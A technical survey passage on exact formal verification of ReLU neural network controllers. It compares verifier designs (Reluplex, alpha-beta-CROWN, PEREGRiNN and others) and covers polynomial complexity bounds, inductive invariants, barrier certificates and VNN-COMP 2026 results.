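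The original task is to prove safety for every choice the pilot might make. The competition allows a simpler version for tools that can't handle this efficiently, and the tools with published results fix the choice in advance, either to the middle acceleration or to the one that brings the aircraft closest together. Every 2026 run of this version took less than half a second. With the acceleration that brings the aircraft closest together, the tools found violations for three of the four initial climb rates, and these are also violations of the original task.

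For the remaining climb rate, −19.5 feet per second, the tools proved safety under both rules. These proofs don't cover every sequence of choices, because an acceleration that brings the aircraft closer now may also change the later advice. An SMC solver could check all the sequences with a single formula, and a reachability tool could follow each choice as a separate branch. This case would therefore make a fair first test of the two methods.

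## Other exact verifiers and proofs for unlimited time

Several other solvers answer the same satisfiable-or-unsatisfiable queries as SMC and also search over ReLU phases. They differ in how much they check before fixing a phase, which neuron they split on and what they keep from a failed branch.

One query that shows the differences is whether any state of the two-neuron loop in [−1.6, 1] can move below −1.6 in one step. The loop maps [−1.6, 1] exactly onto [−1.5, 0.5], so the query is unsatisfiable. With the plain encoding, SatEX must rule out all four phase assignments, as it did for the start region [−1, 1].

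### Simplex with repairs

The simplex method solves linear programs by keeping a value for every variable and adjusting the values until all constraints hold. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends it to ReLUs. A neuron's weighted sum z and output y may temporarily break the rule y = max(0, z). The solver repeatedly corrects a variable that is outside its bounds or a neuron that breaks the rule. It splits on a neuron's phase only after it has repaired that neuron more than a set number of times.

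A satisfiable query may need no split. Suppose the target is x' ≤ −1.2 and the solver starts with x, h1 and h2 at 0, which makes x' too high. It might first raise h1 to 1.2. This meets the target but breaks h1 = max(0, x), so the solver sets h1 back to 0 and lowers x to −0.8. Now x' = −1.2 and both ReLU constraints hold, so the solver has found a violation without fixing a phase.

For the target below −1.6, the repairs keep failing, so the solver splits on a neuron, for example h2. If h2 is active, x is at most −1, so h1 must be inactive. Then x' = −0.5x − 2 is at least −1.5, which contradicts the target. If h2 is inactive, the solver splits on h1 and rules out the remaining two cases. It checks three branches instead of four because the bound on x made a split on h1 unnecessary when h2 was active.

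Derived bounds also show which split caused a contradiction. In an example from Katz and colleagues, the solver has made eight nested splits and reaches a conflict caused by the fifth, so it can undo the eighth, seventh and sixth at once. A conflict clause lets the solver backtrack in the same way and also stays in force for the rest of the search.

Reluplex proved properties of 45 prototype networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with 300 ReLUs. It uses floating-point arithmetic because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. It periodically measures the accumulated rounding error and rebuilds its equations if the error is too large, but Katz and colleagues state that this does not guarantee soundness. Its successor, Marabou, also uses a modified simplex method and addresses this gap with the proof production described earlier.

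### Relaxing first, splitting second

A mixed-integer solver first solves a relaxation in which each 0–1 variable can take any value from 0 to 1. It can also minimise x' directly instead of testing a target. On [−1.6, 1], the relaxation allows h1 to be as high as (x + 1.6)/2.6. The minimum is about −1.73, at x = −1, where the relaxed h1 is 0.23 but the true output is 0. Since −1.73 is below −1.6, the solver has to branch, and it branches on h1 because the phase variable of h1 is fractional, at 0.23. With h1 active, x' is at least 0. With h1 inactive, it is at least −1.5. The solver therefore answers the query with three linear programs. It never has to fix the phase of h2, because the inequalities h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ −x − 1 are enough.

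The verifier α,β-CROWN replaces the linear programs with a method that needs much less computation. It checks whether a function F is positive everywhere in a box, here F(x) = x' + 1.6. It works back from the output to the input, replacing each ReLU with a line above or below it, until F has a lower bound that is affine in x. The minimum of an affine function over a box is at a corner, so no optimiser is needed. According to Li and colleagues, one pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. In the example, the best lines give the same −1.73 as the linear program.

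If the bound is inconclusive, α,β-CROWN can split the box or split on a neuron's phase. Halving the box [−1.6, 1] at −0.3 gives lower bounds of −1.5 on the left and −0.45 on the right, which settles the query. With several state variables, a common rule is to cut along the variable with the largest product of its coefficient in the affine bound and the box's width in that direction. If α,β-CROWN splits on a neuron's phase instead, it adds the resulting condition to the bound with an optimised multiplier.

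In a typical control problem, the verifier first uses gradients to search for a violation, then tries a single pass without splitting, and starts branching only if both fail. If the time limit runs out, it returns "unknown". For smaller networks, it can pass its bounds to a mixed-integer solver instead.

### PEREGRiNN

Khedr and Shoukry, who both worked on the robot study, later built a ReLU verifier with Ferlez that does not use SMC's SAT solver. *PEREGRiNN* (Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2020) fixes the phase of one neuron at a time, layer by layer, and solves a convex program after each choice. For each neuron whose phase is not yet fixed, the program includes y ≥ 0 and y ≥ z, inequalities that the earlier SMC encoding left out.

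Convex programs in this kind of search usually return only "feasible" or "infeasible". PEREGRiNN also minimises the sum of the slacks y − z, which pushes the solution towards values that a real network could produce. In the example query, the optimum is x = −1, h2 = 0 and h1 = 0.1. Only h1 differs from its true output, which is 0, so the search splits on it. Both branches are infeasible, and the proof again takes three programs.

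In larger networks several neurons have impossible values, and the search picks the neuron with the largest slack in the earliest open layer. Weights in the objective push as much slack as possible into that layer. SatEX's prefix-based method also weights slacks by position, but it pushes them to the end of the sequence to locate a conflict.

Khedr and colleagues tested PEREGRiNN on 300 robustness tasks for digit-recognition networks with 512 to 1,536 ReLUs, but not on control loops. It was on average 1.85 times as fast as Marabou and proved 65% more properties. It also beat three other verifiers by smaller margins. Replacing the slack objective with a plain feasibility check made PEREGRiNN slower on the harder tasks.

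### What a failed branch leaves behind

| Engine | Check before all phases are fixed | Splits on | Kept from a failed branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| SatEX | none | all phases at once | a conflict clause |
| Reluplex | simplex with repairs, derived bounds | a neuron that repairs cannot fix | the split that caused the conflict |
| Mixed-integer solver | linear relaxation | a fractional 0–1 variable | usually little, though some solvers derive new constraints |
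| PEREGRiNN | linear relaxation with slack objective | the largest slack in the earliest open layer | nothing beyond the closed branch |
| α,β-CROWN | linear bounds | the input box or a phase | cutting planes, in some versions |
| NeuralSAT | linear bounds | a phase | a conflict clause |

The cutting planes in the α,β-CROWN row are closely related to conflict clauses. Suppose the search has shown that h1 and h2 cannot both be active. This fact can be written as the clause ¬b1 ∨ ¬b2 or as the linear inequality b1 + b2 ≤ 1. The inequality also rules out fractional values such as b1 = b2 = 0.7, so it tightens the relaxation in every other branch, whereas the clause has no effect until the solver fixes one of the two phases. BICCOS, an extension of α,β-CROWN, infers such cuts from branches it has already closed.

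For most ReLU queries, a strong check before splitting matters more than learning afterwards. In the two-neuron example, the two inequalities for h2 alone would reduce the clauses SMC needs from four to two.

### Current scale

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* compared 13 tools on 3,618 problems from 30 benchmarks. α,β-CROWN came first. Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second. It combines most of the techniques above, including star sets, mixed-integer solving and branch and bound on a GPU. NeuralSAT, which uses clause learning, came fourth, so clause learning is competitive when combined with bounds. NNV and CORA, which also analyse closed loops with reachable sets, came fifth and sixth. Marabou and PEREGRiNN did not take part.

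The networks range up to 138 million parameters, but the control problems among them are much smaller.

| Benchmark | Task | Inputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | stability of a quadrotor moving in a plane | 6 | 275 |
| Cersyve | neural safety certificates for control systems | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 |
| ACAS Xu | advice for avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 | 13,000 |
| TLLVerifyBench | networks with a lattice structure | 2 | 17,000–67 million |
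| VGGNet16 | image classification | 150,000 | 138 million |

Parameter count is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. An image query usually concerns tiny changes to one picture, so most neurons keep their phase. A control query may cover a machine's whole operating range, and many neurons then change phase within it. Branch and bound handles this by dividing the range into many boxes, and Li and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can process tens of thousands of them simultaneously on one GPU. But dividing the range of each of six state variables into 20 parts would produce 64 million boxes, so the method depends on verifying most of the state space with a few large ones.

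### When the number of cases is polynomial

The NP-completeness proof for ReLU verification needs one network input per Boolean variable, but a controller for a small robot has only a few inputs, however many neurons it has. Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) show in *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* that, for two kinds of network with a fixed number of inputs, verification time grows only polynomially with the number of neurons.

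The first kind has a single hidden layer. Each neuron changes phase along a hyperplane, which is a point if there is one input, a line if there are two and a plane if there are three. M hyperplanes cut an n-dimensional space into at most

C(M, 0) + C(M, 1) + … + C(M, n)

regions, where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from M. In the two-neuron loop, the points x = 0 and x = −1 cut the line into 1 + 2 = 3 regions, which is why only three of the four phase assignments occur. For 100 neurons, the bound depends strongly on the number of state variables.

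| State variables | Regions, at most |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5,051 |
| 4 | 4.1 million |
| 6 | 1.3 billion |
| 12 | 1.2 × 10^15 |
| no limit | 2^100, about 1.3 × 10^30 |

A bound on the number of regions would not help if finding them meant testing all 2^M assignments. Ferlez and Shoukry therefore use a known algorithm that moves from each region to its neighbours and lists them all in polynomial time. In every region the network is affine, so one linear program per face of the safe set decides whether the property holds there. If the safe set has r faces and the network m outputs, the worst-case time is

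r · O(m · n² · M^(n+2)/n!)

times the cost of one linear program. For two state variables this grows like M^4 and for six like M^8, before counting the growth of the linear programs themselves.

The second kind is the two-level lattice (TLL) network, which computes the maximum of several minimums of affine functions. The controller in the two-neuron loop can take this form:

u = max(−2x − 2, min(0, −x)).

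A TLL network can change from one affine function to another only where two of them are equal. Here two are equal at x = −2, −1 and 0. The cut at −2 is unnecessary but harmless. N affine functions have N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of hyperplanes is again polynomial.

These results don't make deep networks easy to verify. Any ReLU network can be converted to an equivalent TLL network, but Ferlez and Shoukry point out that the result can be exponentially larger. Unrolling the loop can also multiply the number of regions, because each step can divide every existing region again. The bound is therefore most useful for one-step queries.

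This also applies to the robot study. If the controller has one hidden layer and the state is only a position in the plane, a program could list the regions and solve a linear program in each, without a SAT solver. Ferlez and Shoukry mention such robots as an application.

### One step that proves safety for ever

A one-step query checks whether any state in a candidate set can lead to a state outside it. If none can, the set is an inductive invariant, which can prove safety for unlimited time.

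The query about [−1.6, 1] was half of such a proof. The other half is showing that no state in the set can move above 1, which holds because the highest next state is 0.5. The set is therefore an inductive invariant. Suppose the loop starts in [−1, 1] and the unsafe states are those at or below −1.7. The invariant contains every starting state and no unsafe state, which proves the loop safe for unlimited time without a horizon or a graph.

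In more dimensions, the outside of a polytope with r faces is a union of r half-spaces. The SMC formula can list them as alternatives in one clause, so a single query is enough. *Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* describes the same check with region-by-region linear programs and tests it on random plants, TLL controllers and polytopes. None of the polytopes was invariant, so the program could usually stop at an early counterexample. The test is therefore weak evidence of how long a successful proof would take, because a proof has to cover every region.

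A verifier has to check the whole candidate set, not just its boundary, because in discrete time a state can jump across the boundary without ever being on it. For example, the endpoints of [−1.4, 1] move to −1.3 and 0.5, which are both inside the interval, but the interior state −1 moves to −1.5, which is outside.

A "satisfiable" answer is also weaker here than in a search for violations. If the loop starts in [0, 1], it never visits −1, so the failure of [−1.4, 1] doesn't show whether the loop is safe. The engineer has to try another candidate, such as [0, 1]. Finding a good candidate is often harder than checking it. The robot study's graph search constructs one automatically but needs many queries.

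### Invariants need a margin

The interval [−1.5, 1] is also an invariant, since the loop maps it onto [−1.5, 0.5]. But the loop maps the state −1 to −1.5, the interval's lower endpoint, so SatEX's slack test would report an escape at any tolerance, as it did earlier for the target x' < −1.5.

With [−1.6, 1], the next state stays at least 0.1 away from the edge. A false escape would require a total slack of 0.05, as in the earlier query with this target, so a tolerance of 0.001 is safe. But the engineer can't always choose a set with this much margin. If the unsafe states began at −1.5001, any interval that reached up to 1 and avoided them would have a margin of less than 0.0001.

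*VNN-COMP 2026* changed its rules because of the same problem. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could report a violation, and both could be marked correct. Now the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. If the output meets its constraints only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but the counterexample no longer counts as evidence against tools that proved the property. The organisers acknowledge that the reference output is itself a floating-point result, so cases very close to the boundary can still be decided either way.

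### Barrier functions

An invariant doesn't have to be a polytope. A barrier certificate is a function b(x) such that the set where b(x) ≥ 0 contains all starting states, contains no unsafe ones and is invariant. The function can itself be a ReLU network. For the two-neuron loop,

b(x) = 1.3 − max(0, x + 0.3) − max(0, −x − 0.3)

is at least zero exactly on [−1.6, 1]. Larger networks can describe sets with dents or holes, which no single polytope can match.

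In discrete time, a violation is a state with b(x) ≥ 0 and b(g(x)) < 0. The controller and both copies of b are piecewise linear, so this query fits the SMC grammar, and the other engines can handle it too. α,β-CROWN accepts only boxes as input regions, so Li and colleagues require every state in a surrounding box either to lie outside the set or to satisfy the condition. They do the same for Lyapunov functions, which decrease along every trajectory and are used to prove that the state converges to a target as well as staying in the set.

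The verifier can also help find the certificate. Its bounds are differentiable with respect to the weights, so training can improve the proven worst case. For the planar quadrotor, a model trained this way was five times faster to verify than one trained on individual counterexamples.

### Exact checks in continuous time

In continuous time, trajectories can't jump, so it is enough to check that the motion never points out of the set at its boundary. For a smooth barrier, this is a condition on its gradient, but a ReLU barrier has corners, where the gradient doesn't exist.

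Zhang, Wu, Vorobeychik and Clark published an exact condition for this case in 2023. It treats corners separately and considers every combination of the linear regions that meet at each one. If ten regions meet at a point, there are 2^10 − 1 = 1,023 combinations. The condition also contains strict inequalities, which optimisers can't handle exactly. Ren, Xue and colleagues write in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* that implementations have to replace the condition with a stricter one, so a failed check doesn't prove that the original condition is violated.

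Ren and colleagues' own paper, published at the AAAI conference in 2026, removes the combinations. Let the system be x˙ = f(x), where x˙ is the rate of change of x, and let the barrier be w·x + c in a given region. The set is invariant if and only if

w·f(x) ≥ 0

at every boundary point of every region that contains a full flat piece of the boundary. Corners need no separate check, since each one belongs to the flat pieces that meet there. The theorem assumes that the set is regular, which excludes cases such as isolated points.

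The algorithm picks one point inside the set and one outside, repeatedly halves the segment between them until it finds a region on the boundary, and then follows the boundary from region to region. This finds all the relevant regions if the boundary is connected. If f is linear, a linear program decides each region. For polynomial f, an SMT solver such as Z3 can give a sound and complete answer. For other functions, Ren and colleagues use dReal, which is only δ-complete, so a reported violation may be a false alarm.

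They tested 24 barriers and proved 17 correct and 7 incorrect. The 2023 method settled 5, returned "unknown" for 13 and crashed on 6. Running times still rise steeply with the dimension of the system and the size of the barrier. Checking a barrier with 128 neurons in one layer took 205 seconds for a two-dimensional system. For a four-dimensional system, a barrier with 16 neurons took 10 seconds and one with 48 took almost three hours. For a six-dimensional system, a barrier with 20 neurons took five and a half hours. The closed-loop dynamics in these tests were given as formulas. If a ReLU controller is part of f, the program must also split each region wherever the controller changes phase.

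### Reusing a proof from control theory

For many machines, engineers already know a rule that guarantees safety. A car that approaches another at relative speed v and can brake at rate B needs a gap p of at least v²/(2B). At 10 metres per second and a braking rate of 5 metres per second squared, the minimum gap is 10 metres. Any controller that always leaves enough room to brake is safe.

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, turn such rules into proofs about neural controllers. Their method, VerSAILLE, has three steps:

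1. An engineer proves, with a proof assistant, that every controller obeying the rule is safe for unlimited time. The proof covers the plant's differential equations and supplies an invariant.
2. A program derives from this proof a formula that lists the allowed outputs for each state.
3. A neural network verifier checks that the network's output is allowed in every state of the invariant.

The last step involves only the network, since the first step has already accounted for the plant. This formula relates each output to the state that produces it. A plain range of outputs would not be enough, as the two-neuron loop showed.

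The formulas are often polynomial, while most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. SMC would also be hard to apply, although it supports curved constraints. For example, for an approaching car, the states with p ≥ v²/(2B) form a convex set, so a violation is the negation of a convex constraint, which SMC's grammar does not allow.

Mosaic, the second part of the work, handles polynomial constraints. It encloses them between linear ones and splits the query into simple parts for an ordinary verifier. When the verifier reports a possible violation, Mosaic uses an SMT solver to decide the polynomial question in the surrounding region where the network is affine. The combination is sound and complete for piecewise-linear networks, and it can list all the unsafe regions instead of a single counterexample.

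Teuber and colleagues applied the method to adaptive cruise control, steering under uncertainty and vertical aircraft collision avoidance. For the aircraft, they proved safety for unlimited time in some scenarios and listed the counterexample regions in the others. The closed-loop tools they compared it with could not give unlimited-time guarantees because their approximation errors were too large. The method's drawback is that its first step needs a rule that someone can state and prove.

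### When SMC would still be the better choice

For one step of a loop with a ReLU network and simple regions, an SMC solver like SatEX has little advantage over the alternatives. If the network is shallow and the state has two or three variables, a program that lists the network's linear regions is simpler. For deeper networks, linear bounds give a verifier far more information at the start of its search. No published experiment compares SatEX with α,β-CROWN on a control loop, but SatEX's lack of a relaxation and its long clauses suggest that it would do worse.

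The case for SMC is stronger when the network is a small part of a large logical problem. A mission might require a drone to visit several sites in any order, avoid dozens of obstacles and switch between flight modes, with a small network choosing the motor forces. A pilot who can choose freely at each step, as in VerticalCAS, also adds logical alternatives. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can handle "and" and "or" in a specification, but they don't reason about a long chain of such choices the way a SAT solver does. SatEX's largest gains over a mixed-integer solver came on formulas with mostly Boolean constraints.

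Curved convex constraints and unbounded state spaces are weaker reasons to use SMC. It handles both without approximation or big-M constants, but most control problems have bounded regions, and mixed-integer solvers can also handle many convex constraints.

Even for a mission with a lot of logic, the best tool would probably keep SatEX's SAT solver and conflict clauses but add linear bounds for the network and check for conflicts after every few decisions. NeuralSAT and the SAT-based version of Marabou already work this way for networks. Extending one of them to plants with modes and obstacles looks more promising than adding relaxations to SatEX one at a time.
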